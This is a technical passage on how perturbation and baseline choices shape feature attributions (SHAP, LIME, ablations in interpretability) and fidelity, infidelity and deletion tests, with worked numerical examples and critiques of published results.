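Width can also change an attribution's sign. Suppose a model has one feature and gives an applicant a score of 5. Half of the dataset is people similar to her, who score 6, and the other half is very different people, who score 1. Relative to the whole dataset, whose average is 3.5, her feature contributes $+1.5$. Relative to people like her, it contributes $-1$. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) describe such a case in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* to motivate Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to replacement values close to $x$. They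 also test a function that returns $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. On each side of zero, SHAP and LIME give $x_1$ a constant attribution, while Neighbourhood SHAP gives it less credit the farther it is from zero.

Neighbourhood SHAP becomes ordinary SHAP as its width grows. When the width shrinks towards zero, every attribution does too, because the replacement values approach the originals. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the attributions over a range of widths. This takes little computation, since changing the width only reweights outputs the analyst already has.

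LIME's kernel width is harder to interpret. LIME typically turns off half of its switches, so most of the inputs it generates are far from $x$. The kernel can reweight these inputs but cannot create closer ones. Tan and colleagues applied LIME to photographs and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. $R^2$ was close to zero at kernel widths of 0.25 (the default for images) and 0.5. The surrogate was almost constant, so its coefficients contained very little information about the model.

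Gaudel and colleagues found the same failure in LIME's version for tabular data, using a random forest trained on a wine dataset. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient for one wine was zero. Increasing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features, and Gaudel and colleagues note that the default comes with no explanation. For the two wines they plotted, the surrogate never accounted for more than about 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs.

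As with images, a narrow kernel gives the altered inputs almost no weight. Nearly all the weight falls on $x$ itself, and a constant fits a single point perfectly. LIME's samples don't get closer to $x$ as the kernel narrows, so they don't reflect LIME's premise that a model looks simpler from closer up and a linear surrogate should therefore fit better, though that may be true of the model.

S-LIME avoids this by drawing the samples from a narrower range. As the width approaches zero, its coefficients approach the gradient with respect to the surrogate features, if that gradient exists. For a random forest they still become zero, because a forest's output is flat almost everywhere. These zeros correctly describe the forest at that scale, whereas LIME's result from having almost no usable data. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge that S-LIME's zeros are also useless, and suggest a larger width.

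### Features that depend on each other

When features are correlated, the analyst must also decide whether the replacement value for one feature should depend on the values of the others. Suppose a dataset records the same measurement twice, so that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Both features have a mean of 0. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the input is $(1, 1)$.

SHAP needs the output $v(S)$ when only the features in $S$ are known. There are two common definitions:

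$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The interventional value, which some papers call marginal, fills in the missing features $\bar S$ from a random row of the data, ignoring the known features. The conditional value averages only over rows whose known features match those of $x$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two agree only when the features are independent.

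| | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $(1,\ 0)$ |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ |

The only difference is in $v(\{2\})$. When $x_2 = 1$, filling in $x_1$ from a random row gives an average output of 0, but using the fact that $x_1$ must equal $x_2$ gives an output of 1. For normally distributed features with unit variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional Shapley values are $(1 - \rho/2,\ \rho/2)$, so credit moves gradually from $x_1$ to $x_2$ as the correlation increases.

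The argument for the interventional value is that this model never uses $x_2$. Changing $x_2$ alone cannot change the output, so it seems wrong to give it half of the credit. The Shapley value guarantees zero credit only to a feature that never changes $v$, and under the conditional definition $x_2$ changes $v$ because it provides information about $x_1$, even though it has no effect on $f$. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues cite this credit to unrelated features as the reason conditional values are controversial. An auditor who asked whether a lender's model uses the applicant's postcode could get a positive attribution merely because postcode predicts income.

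The argument for the conditional value is that it gives the same attributions to models that agree on every row that could occur. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ agree on all such rows, and the conditional attribution is $(0.5, 0.5)$ for each. Their interventional attributions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, even though an accident of training, such as the random seed, may determine which model a developer gets. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome, and has little interest in the model itself, has good reason to prefer the conditional attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues describe the wider disagreement as one between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data".

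In practice, interventional values need only rows from the dataset, while conditional values require an estimate of how every group of features depends on the others. Errors in that estimate become errors in the attribution. In the example, an analyst who didn't notice that $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ would calculate $v(\{2\}) = 0$ and report $(1, 0)$ as the conditional result.

### Inputs unlike the training data

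The interventional value is computed by running the model on inputs that combine parts of different rows. If one feature is a copy of another, these can include inputs such as $(1, -0.7)$, which is out of distribution because the two features are always equal in the data. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show the same effect for data that lie on a ring. If the ring has a radius of 1, the points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on it, but swapping their first coordinates gives $(0, 0)$, which is at the ring's centre, and $(1, 1)$, which is outside it.

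Such inputs cause no problem when the model is $f = x_1$, because we know the formula. But for a neural network, an attribution can depend heavily on outputs that nobody has checked against reality.

A dishonest developer can also exploit this dependence on the perturbation. They can train a classifier to distinguish real rows from the hybrids that SHAP creates, then use it to build a model that discriminates by race on real people but uses a harmless feature on hybrids. SHAP runs the model mostly on hybrids, so the harmless feature gets much of the credit. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested this attack on a dataset about reoffending. Without the attack, both KernelSHAP and Neighbourhood SHAP gave credit only to race. Averaged over ten runs, the attack distorted KernelSHAP's attributions more than Neighbourhood SHAP's. Classifiers found it harder to recognise hybrids built from nearby rows,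 which probably explains the difference. But a narrower neighbourhood also changes which rows a person is compared with, so it doesn't simply repair the original attribution.

Gradient methods have a similar problem. Integrated Gradients evaluates the model on blends of the baseline and the input, and Sturmfels and colleagues point out that these blends do not generally belong to the training distribution. Using real photographs as baselines doesn't prevent this, because blending two photographs produces an image that looks like a double exposure.

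A developer who wants to know how a model behaves when a sensor fails may care a great deal about the model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs. But those outputs are much weaker evidence of how the model makes decisions about the people it evaluates.

### Replacing internal activations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations, face the same choice when they ablate a component, which means overwriting its activation and measuring the effect on the output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several options. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input. The paper uses zero ablation for its main experiments but calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check. *Size-Matched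 Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often don't state the replacement value or the reference distribution, even though results depend on them.

The choice of replacement can determine whether a finding appears at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit, a subset of a network's components that performs a task, works better on the band of inputs it was found on than circuits found on other bands do. Under resample ablation the advantage was statistically significant in every model ($p \le 0.028$), but under mean ablation it was significant in none ($p$ between 0.09 and 0.21). Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than from real specialisation. The disagreement between ablation methods supports that conclusion,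 but the zero-ablation result is weak evidence on its own. Zero ablation at the finest level left the larger models with an accuracy of at most 0.5%, so no circuit could do much better than another.

Resampling can also hide a component, just as a black baseline hides black pixels. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) discusses activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on a paired prompt. In one task, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching left the activations that carried the name unchanged, even though the model needed them to copy the name into its answer. The paper prefers mean ablation, which finds more complete circuits. In early experiments, circuits found by patching scored well more easily but were unsatisfying on inspection.

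Some findings depend less on the choice of perturbation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup attention heads, which take over when another head stops working. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone finds backups poorly, for the same reason that occlusion misses redundant features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, that ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.75 with the mean, 0.69 with resampling and 0.70 with Gaussian noise. The paper's own method, which accounts for what happens when other heads are missing, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. How ablations were combined mattered more than the replacement value, though this was one task on one small language model.

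The perturbation is still a choice in sparse autoencoders, even though zero has an obvious meaning there. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Zero means that a feature is inactive, as it usually is, so it represents absence better here than it does for an ordinary activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) sets selected features to zero and adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that this error doesn't affect the comparison. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and architecture, by more than the average drop from ablating random features of similar frequency and size. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) chooses ablation because it "has no strength to tune", unlike interventions that add an adjustable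 amount of a feature. But subtracting a feature's whole contribution still compares it with zero, which is itself a choice of baseline.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used two replacements. They analysed sentiment in movie reviews with features from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They set features to zero when ablating them, but used the average activation as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and a single-gradient method, because about 87% of the features are zero and a zero baseline would have given every inactive feature an attribution of zero.

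The two choices give different results for an inactive feature. Ablating it changes nothing, because it is already zero. But if its average activation is $\mu$, its attribution is $-\mu$ times the slope, which is usually not zero. This can greatly change how well attributions agree with ablation effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed ranked features by average attribution for one of their two classifiers and compared the ranking with the effect of ablating them in individual sentences. The mean correlation was $-0.27$ when they included inactive features and $+0.29$ when they did not.

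Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that Integrated Gradients, the single-gradient method and SHAP agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects of interventions. The difference in baselines can't be the whole explanation, because the attributions were for a small classifier trained on the features, while the interventions measured the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". Still, agreement among methods that share a baseline and a target is weak evidence that any of them has identified what drives the model.

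### Is the dependence a defect?

The main defence of attribution is that every statement about how much something mattered depends on a comparison, and that this dependence is not a fault if the analyst declares the comparison and it suits the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes roughly this position. It argues that "which of two explanations is correct?" is usually an ill-posed question, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions. Tan and colleagues go further and treat the free choice of distribution as an advantage, since users can match it to the size of the neighbourhood they care about.

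This defence seems right, but it depends on both of its conditions. Suppose a lender's score is income minus twice the applicant's debts, in thousands of dollars, and the pass mark is 30. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10 scores 20, and the lender refuses her.

| Compared with | Average income | Average debts | Contribution of income | Contribution of debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
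| All applicants | 35 | 15 | $+5$ | $+10$ |
| Approved applicants | 60 | 5 | $-20$ | $-10$ |

If the lender uses all applicants as the baseline and says so, it can truthfully tell her that both her income and her debts counted in her favour. This correctly describes how she differs from the average applicant, but she asked why the lender refused her, and the second comparison is closer to that question. Declaring the baseline lets her notice the mismatch only if she knows enough to ask for a different baseline. Someone with an interest in the result can also try several baselines and declare the most convenient one.

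Other kinds of dependence can't be justified by saying that different perturbations answer different questions about the model. LIME's coefficients can fall to zero because the kernel gives almost no weight to nearly all of the samples, and those zeros don't answer any question about the model. The same problem arises when an attribution changes because a developer subtracted the average from each feature and the analyst kept replacing features with zero, which now stands for the average.

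Some conclusions are the same for every perturbation. In the running example, replacing $x_1$ with any value $b_1$ gives it an occlusion attribution of $1 - \min(b_1, 1)$, which is never negative. An analyst can therefore say, without choosing a baseline, that no replacement for $x_1$ would have raised the output.

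## What does a fidelity score on synthetic neighbours measure?

Researchers check an attribution against the behaviour of the model it is meant to describe, and call the degree of match fidelity or faithfulness. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and report that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. That figure covers all the explainability papers, only 18% of which were about feature attribution. It is also approximate, because a language model read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 22 of the 25 cases they compared.

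They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality had been a challenge, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small and may overrepresent people who found explanations useful.

An analyst typically tests fidelity by generating altered copies of the input, using the explanation to predict the model's outputs on them, and comparing the predictions with the real outputs. Generating the copies requires a perturbation distribution, so the analyst must again make the choice that affected the attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that LIME's neighbourhood is a free parameter with no stated meaning, and the same is true of many test neighbourhoods.

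### Testing a surrogate on its own neighbours

A surrogate such as LIME's predicts an output for every altered input. The usual score for these predictions is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \big(f(a_k) - s(a_k)\big)^2}{\sum_k \big(f(a_k) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

where $a_k$ is an altered input, $s$ is the surrogate and $\bar f$ is the model's average output on the altered inputs. A score of 1 means that the surrogate predicts every output exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than the average.

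Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, use this score to evaluate CALIME, a version of LIME whose samples follow causal relationships inferred from the data. For example, if CALIME changes a bank customer's age, it also changes her level of education. They compute $R^2$ on the same synthetic neighbours they used to fit the surrogate. A model usually does better on the data it was fitted to than on new data, although the difference is small when there are many samples and few features.

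Fidelity scores are hard to compare between methods because each method generates its own neighbours. On a wine dataset, LIME had an $R^2$ of 0.489 and CALIME 0.683. But the average distance from a synthetic wine to the nearest real one was 0.234 for LIME and 0.092 for CALIME, and Cinquini and Guidotti say that CALIME generally produces a closer and denser neighbourhood. A linear surrogate usually fits better over a smaller region, so some of CALIME's improvement may come from an easier test, and the published scores don't show how much.

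In the running example, $f = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, changing only the scale of the noise changes the fidelity score. A linear surrogate fitted to copies of the input with Gaussian noise has an $R^2$ of 1.00 when the standard deviation is 0.1, 0.86 when it is 1, and 0.82 when it is 2.

Even a perfect score doesn't single out one explanation, because two surrogates for the same prediction can both score perfectly and rank the features in opposite orders. The surrogate fitted with the narrowest noise has weights of $(0, 0.5)$ and an $R^2$ of 1. LIME's surrogate has weights of $(1, 0.5)$ and also has an $R^2$ of 1 on the on/off samples that LIME generates.

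Newer work has only partly changed this practice. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fits a surrogate to pairs of inputs on either side of the model's decision boundary. It finds each pair by changing a neighbour of $x$ by a small amount until its classification flips, then changing the result until the classification flips back. It computes $R^2$ on separate neighbours of $x$, made with Gaussian noise, so the score does not measure how well the surrogate fits its own training points.

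Khadka and colleagues test each method on neighbours from that method's own sampling procedure, so the scores come from different inputs. Averaged over 18 models, the best version of ABLE has an $R^2$ of 0.91 and LIME has 0.50. ABLE's test points lie within 0.2 of $x$, measured in standard deviations of the features. Khadka and colleagues chose this radius after trying five, partly because it gave the highest fidelity.

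LIME samples much more widely. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) reports that LIME's default for tabular data draws values from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset, wherever $x$ is. With the 23 features in one of ABLE's credit datasets, such samples are typically at least 4.8 from $x$. ABLE may well be the better surrogate, but Khadka and colleagues would have to test every method on the same points to establish that.

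### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced a score that works for any list of weights, whether or not a surrogate produced them. Let $I$ be a random vector of changes, which the analyst subtracts from $x$, and let $\mu$ be its distribution. The infidelity of an explanation $\phi$ is

$$\operatorname{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\big)^2\Big].$$

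The term $I^\top \phi = \sum_i I_i \phi_i$ is the drop in output that the explanation predicts, and $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them, so lower is better. It adapts a measure from Ancona and colleagues, who correlated the sum of the attributions for a set of features with the drop in output after setting those features to zero. Correlation ignores the scale of the attributions, whereas infidelity penalises predicted drops of the wrong size.

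Two explanations of the running example are $A = (0, 0.5)$ and $B = (0.5, 0.5)$. $A$ is the gradient at $(2, 1)$. $B$ is the occlusion attribution $(1, 0.5)$ with each entry divided by its feature's value, which converts it to output per unit of that feature.

Suppose $I$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first feature almost never falls from 2 to below 1, so the actual drop is $0.5\,I_2$. $A$ predicts this drop, so its infidelity is essentially 0. $B$ predicts $0.5\,I_1 + 0.5\,I_2$, so its infidelity is $\mathbb{E}[(0.5\,I_1)^2] = 0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.0025$.

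Now suppose that $I$ sets one of the two features to zero, chosen with equal probability. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1. $A$ predicts no change, so its squared error is 1, while $B$ correctly predicts $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output by 0.5, as both explanations predict. $A$ therefore has an infidelity of 0.5 and $B$ has an infidelity of 0. Under each perturbation, the explanation whose method matches it has an infidelity of 0, and the other explanation has a higher infidelity.

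The score also depends on converting units correctly. If an analyst uses the occlusion attribution $(1, 0.5)$ as the weights without dividing by the input, the predicted drop for $x_1$ is 2 instead of 1. The infidelity is then 0.5, the same as for $A$, even though the test uses occlusion's own perturbation. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing explanations that are rates separately from those that are amounts of output.

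### The best explanation for each perturbation

Minimising infidelity is an ordinary least-squares problem. Write $\Delta = f(x) - f(x - I)$ for the actual drop and $M = \mathbb{E}[I I^\top]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\phi$ to zero gives

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(I^\top \phi - \Delta)\big] = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \phi^* = M^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[I \Delta]$$

if $M$ is invertible. Yeh and colleagues write the same solution as a weighted average of the slopes that Integrated Gradients computes along each line from $x - I$ to $x$. The two forms agree because completeness makes those slopes account for the whole of $\Delta$ on every line.

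The infidelity of any other explanation follows by substituting $\phi = \phi^* + (\phi - \phi^*)$ and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because $\phi^*$ solves the equation above, which leaves

$$\operatorname{INFD}(\phi) = \operatorname{INFD}(\phi^*) + (\phi - \phi^*)^\top M\,(\phi - \phi^*).$$

The first term is the error that remains with the best possible weights. It depends on how nonlinear the model is over the perturbations, and it is the same for every explanation. Only the second term, which measures the distance from $\phi^*$, varies between explanations. An analyst who ranks explanations of one prediction by infidelity is therefore ranking them by how close they are to the explanation designed for that perturbation distribution.

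In the running example with a standard deviation of 1, the best weights are about $(0.16, 0.5)$, with an infidelity of 0.050, compared with 0.075 for $A$ and 0.167 for $B$. So two thirds of $A$'s infidelity comes from the bend in the function and would remain whatever weights we chose.

Different perturbations lead to different standard methods:

| Perturbation | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
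|---|---|
| Tiny step in one feature at a time | Gradient |
| Gaussian noise around $x$ | SmoothGrad with the same noise |
| One feature at a time set to zero | Occlusion, divided by the input |
| Random sets of features set to zero, with the Shapley kernel | Shapley values, divided by the input |
| All features moved to the baseline together | Any explanation that satisfies completeness, divided by the input's difference from the baseline |

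Except for the SmoothGrad result, these results come from Yeh and colleagues. For occlusion, each perturbation changes only one feature, so the least-squares problem splits into a separate equation for each feature. This equation is $x_i \phi_i = \Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the drop in the model's output after setting feature $i$ to zero. Its solution is $\phi_i = \Delta_i / x_i$, and multiplying by $x_i$ recovers the occlusion attribution. If the perturbation is instead a step of size $\epsilon$, $\phi_i$ is the drop divided by $\epsilon$, which approaches the derivative as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The SmoothGrad result follows from Stein's lemma, since $\phi^*$ is then the slope of a linear regression on Gaussian noise.

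The Shapley result also requires, as KernelSHAP does, that the explanation exactly predict the drop in the model's output when all features are removed together. Without this condition, the best weights for the redundant model $g$ at $(1, 1)$ are the occlusion attribution, $(0, 0)$, instead of the Shapley values.

When every perturbation moves all the features to the baseline, there is only one prediction to get right and $M$ is not invertible. In the running example with a zero baseline, any weights that satisfy $2\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1.5$ have an infidelity of 0. These include $B$, but also $(0, 1.5)$, which attributes the entire output to $x_2$. A perfect score can therefore be almost uninformative if the perturbations don't vary the features separately.

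In experiments by Yeh and colleagues, which explanation had the lowest infidelity depended on the perturbation. They tested explanations of image classifiers by removing square patches, and included one they had optimised for square patches. On images of handwritten digits, its infidelity was 0.46, compared with 1.20 for KernelSHAP and 1.88 for Integrated Gradients. On small colour photographs, the figures were 2.27, 5.78 and 16.03. They acknowledge that their explanation was bound to do well because it minimises the score they were testing. When they switched to SHAP's own perturbation, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

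They also found that smoothing an explanation often improves its score. In a test that moved images of digits toward a noisy baseline, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of each image reduced its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. This is probably because the best weights for large changes average the model's slopes over a wide region, and smoothing moves the gradient toward such an average. If so, smoothing should not improve the score for tiny perturbations, for which the plain gradient is already optimal.

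Researchers still use infidelity to measure how well attributions describe a model's local behaviour. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) compute it by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and they call the choice of perturbation distribution crucial. With their choice, the explanation with the best possible infidelity score is SmoothGrad with the same noise, computed for the same output. They also found that infidelity estimates vary considerably without many random perturbations, and they ran the model 640 times to evaluate an explanation. With fewer samples, a small difference between two methods could be due to chance.

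### The no-free-lunch theorem

If each perturbation distribution has its own best explanation, one might hope that some explanation does well on all of them. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han and colleagues prove that this is generally impossible when the model is more complex than the surrogate. Let $\ell(f, s, a)$ be the surrogate's error at the input $a$, and define the distance between the model and the class of surrogates $\mathcal{S}$ as

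$$d(f, \mathcal{S}) = \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max_{a} \ell(f, s, a).$$

Let $d(f, \mathcal{S})$ be the smallest maximum error that any surrogate in $\mathcal{S}$ can achieve over the whole input domain. By the theorem, however well an explanation fits on one neighbourhood of $x$, its largest error on another neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{S})$.

The proof uses a second neighbourhood made up of the points on the straight line from $x$ to the input where the explanation's error is largest over the whole domain. The largest error on this line is therefore the explanation's largest error anywhere, which is at least $d(f, \mathcal{S})$ because $d(f, \mathcal{S})$ is the smallest maximum error that any surrogate achieves.

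We can test this implication on the running example by limiting $x_1$ to values from 0 to 3 and measuring absolute error. The best linear surrogate over the whole domain approximates $\min(x_1, 1)$ by $(1 + x_1)/3$, which is wrong by $1/3$ at $x_1 = 0$, 1 and 3, so $d(f, \mathcal{S}) = 1/3$. The surrogate with weights $A$ that passes through $x$ is $1 + 0.5\,x_2$. Its largest error is 1, at $x_1 = 0$, so the theorem holds in this example.

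But along the line from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, $A$ fails only once $x_1$ drops below 1. $A$ has no error on any neighbourhood within a distance of 1 from $x$. The surrogate with weights $B$, $0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$, is wrong as soon as $x_1$ moves. $A$ therefore scores better on all of these neighbourhoods, except those that never vary $x_1$, where the two tie.

The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists but doesn't limit how far away it is, and the definition of a neighbourhood is broad enough to include a set of inputs that stretches across the domain. The theorem also concerns the largest error, whereas infidelity and $R^2$ average over many inputs. On the line from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, $A$'s average error is 0.25. For small changes, a surrogate can sometimes do better than the theorem suggests. If the model's gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a linear surrogate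 with the gradient at $x$ as its weights is wrong by at most $Lr^2/2$ within a distance $r$ of $x$.

If the model is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{S})$ is zero, so the theorem imposes no limit and the same weights are best on every neighbourhood. For nonlinear models, Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile. That seems right, but some neighbourhoods can still be more suitable than others, and some explanations can still be better than others near $x$.

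Han and colleagues also tested explanations of 100 predictions by a neural network for life expectancy. They took the features each explanation ranked least important and either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. If the ranking is good, these changes should barely affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best with zeros, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best with noise. They report consistent results on their other models and on home-equity loans. This test compares rankings instead of predicted outputs, so it suggests that the dependence on the perturbation isn't limited to squared error.

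### Fidelity at different distances

The theorem doesn't specify where an explanation fails, so it makes sense to measure fidelity at several distances from $x$. Laugel and colleagues do this for surrogates of classifiers. They draw test inputs uniformly from a ball around $x$ and measure how well the surrogate reproduces the model's classifications, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They express the radius of the ball as a percentage of the distance from $x$ to the farthest point in the dataset. They don't use the test inputs to fit the surrogate, and they test every method on the same inputs.

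On a simulated dataset of two interlocking crescents, LIME's fidelity for three predictions was clearly worse in small balls than in large ones. LIME's boundaries for these predictions had similar slopes, although the random forest's real boundary ran in different directions near each one. Laugel and colleagues attribute this to LIME's sampling across the whole dataset, which lets features that matter overall hide those that matter near $x$. This is a serious criticism of a method meant to explain the model locally, and an $R^2$ on LIME's own samples could easily have failed to reveal it.

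Their alternative finds the nearest input that the model classifies differently, then fits a surrogate to samples around that input instead of around $x$. In balls with a radius of 5%, its average fidelity on a credit dataset was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for LIME and 0.70 for LIME with a kernel width tuned to the dataset. On data about tennis matches, the scores were 0.98, 0.85 and 0.83. These comparisons are more convincing than those for CALIME and ABLE because all the methods are tested on the same inputs. They still favour a surrogate of the nearest decision boundary, which is what the new method aims to fit.

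A ball can be too small to be a useful test. The earlier lender's score is income minus twice debts, and the applicant was 10 points below the pass mark. The nearest point on the pass mark is $10/\sqrt{5} \approx 4.5$ away, so the lender refuses everyone in a ball of radius 4 around the applicant. A surrogate that refuses every applicant has perfect accuracy there, but it doesn't show which feature matters. Laugel and colleagues warn about radii too small to reach the decision boundary. Testing the lender's numerical score instead of its yes-or-no decision would avoid the problem, because the score changes within any ball.

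### What a good score establishes

A good fidelity score shows that the explanation predicts the model's outputs well on the test inputs. If a surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.95 on new inputs drawn from a stated distribution, its weights account for most of the variation in the model's output on those inputs, however the analyst obtained the weights. This result is useful if the test inputs represent realistic changes that the analyst cares about.

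A bad score can also be informative. If even the optimal weights have high infidelity relative to the average squared change in output, the model is too nonlinear over those perturbations for any list of weights to describe it, and the analyst needs a narrower neighbourhood or a different kind of explanation. If the optimal weights have low infidelity but the explanation has high infidelity, the method may have failed at its own task. Tan and colleagues found such a failure when they measured a near-zero $R^2$ for LIME on photographs.

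To compare two methods by their fidelity scores, analysts need to use the same test inputs for both. Even then, one method may score better only because its perturbations are more like those in the test. The result is evidence about quality only if there is a reason to care about those inputs in particular.

For a human study, Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen participants used explanations to try to work out which half each classifier relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, but only 47% to 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which is about as good as guessing.

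Yeh and colleagues defined infidelity for this study by perturbing either the left or the right half of the image, which matches the question participants had to answer. The study had only 32 answers for each explanation method. Among the three standard methods, infidelity ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, but participants' accuracy stayed close to chance. The study is therefore better evidence for matching the perturbation to the question than for infidelity as a general measure of how useful an explanation is.

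## Do tests that delete or insert features avoid the problem?

Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore features in the order an attribution ranks them, and measure how quickly the model's output changes. They use only the ranking, so the attribution doesn't have to predict any outputs, as it does for fidelity scores. The analyst still has to replace each removed feature with something, and a different replacement can change which attribution method scores best.

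### How the tests work

A deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with its baseline value, run the model and record the output. Then replace the second feature as well, and continue until every feature is at its baseline.
3. Average the recorded outputs.

This average is the area under a curve that plots the output against the share of features replaced. A low score is good, because it means that the output fell early. An insertion test starts with every feature at its baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a high score is good. With $p$ features, the two scores are

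$$\operatorname{Del} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} f\big(x^{-k}\big), \qquad \operatorname{Ins} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} f\big(x^{+k}\big),$$

where $x^{-k}$ is the input with its top $k$ features replaced, and $x^{+k}$ is the input with only its top $k$ features intact. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced this pair of tests in their paper on RISE. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the deletion test under its other common name, pixel flipping.

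Take the linear model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input $(5, 1)$, where the output is 8. The gradient is $(1, 3)$ and ranks $x_2$ first. Gradient times input is $(5, 3)$ and ranks $x_1$ first. With a baseline of zero, the tests give:

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 5, 8 | 6.5 |
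| $x_2$ first | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 3, 8 | 5.5 |

The order from gradient times input scores better on both tests. The tests use only the order of the attributions, not their sizes, so $(500, 3)$ would score as well as $(5, 3)$, although its infidelity would be much higher.

### The best order depends on the replacement

Suppose the analyst changes each feature by the same amount instead of setting it to zero. Moving $x_1$ by 1 changes the output by 1, while moving $x_2$ by 1 changes it by 3. By this test the second feature matters more, and the gradient ranks the two features correctly.

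In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) state this contrast as two propositions about linear models. In the first, the baseline is zero, and gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible deletion score. In the second, the test adds random noise, and the gradient and SmoothGrad get the best possible score.

The first proposition is correct. Setting feature $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. The top feature is missing from all $p$ runs of the model, the second from $p - 1$ runs, and so on. If $(k)$ denotes the feature ranked $k$-th, the score is therefore

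$$\operatorname{Del} = f(x) - \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} (p - k + 1)\, w_{(k)} x_{(k)}.$$

The score is lowest when the largest products come first, which is the order all four methods give. The published proof leaves out the minus sign. Without it, the best order would be reversed, but the proof's stated conclusion is correct.

The second proposition fails as written. Its noise is uniform between 0 and 1, so on average it raises each feature by 0.5 and changes the output by $+w_i/2$. The sum then has a plus sign, so the lowest deletion score goes to the order that starts with the smallest weight. In the example, disturbing $x_1$ first gives average outputs of 8.5 and 10, for a score of 9.25. Disturbing $x_2$ first gives 9.5 and 10, for a score of 9.75. This noise therefore favours the same order as zeros do.

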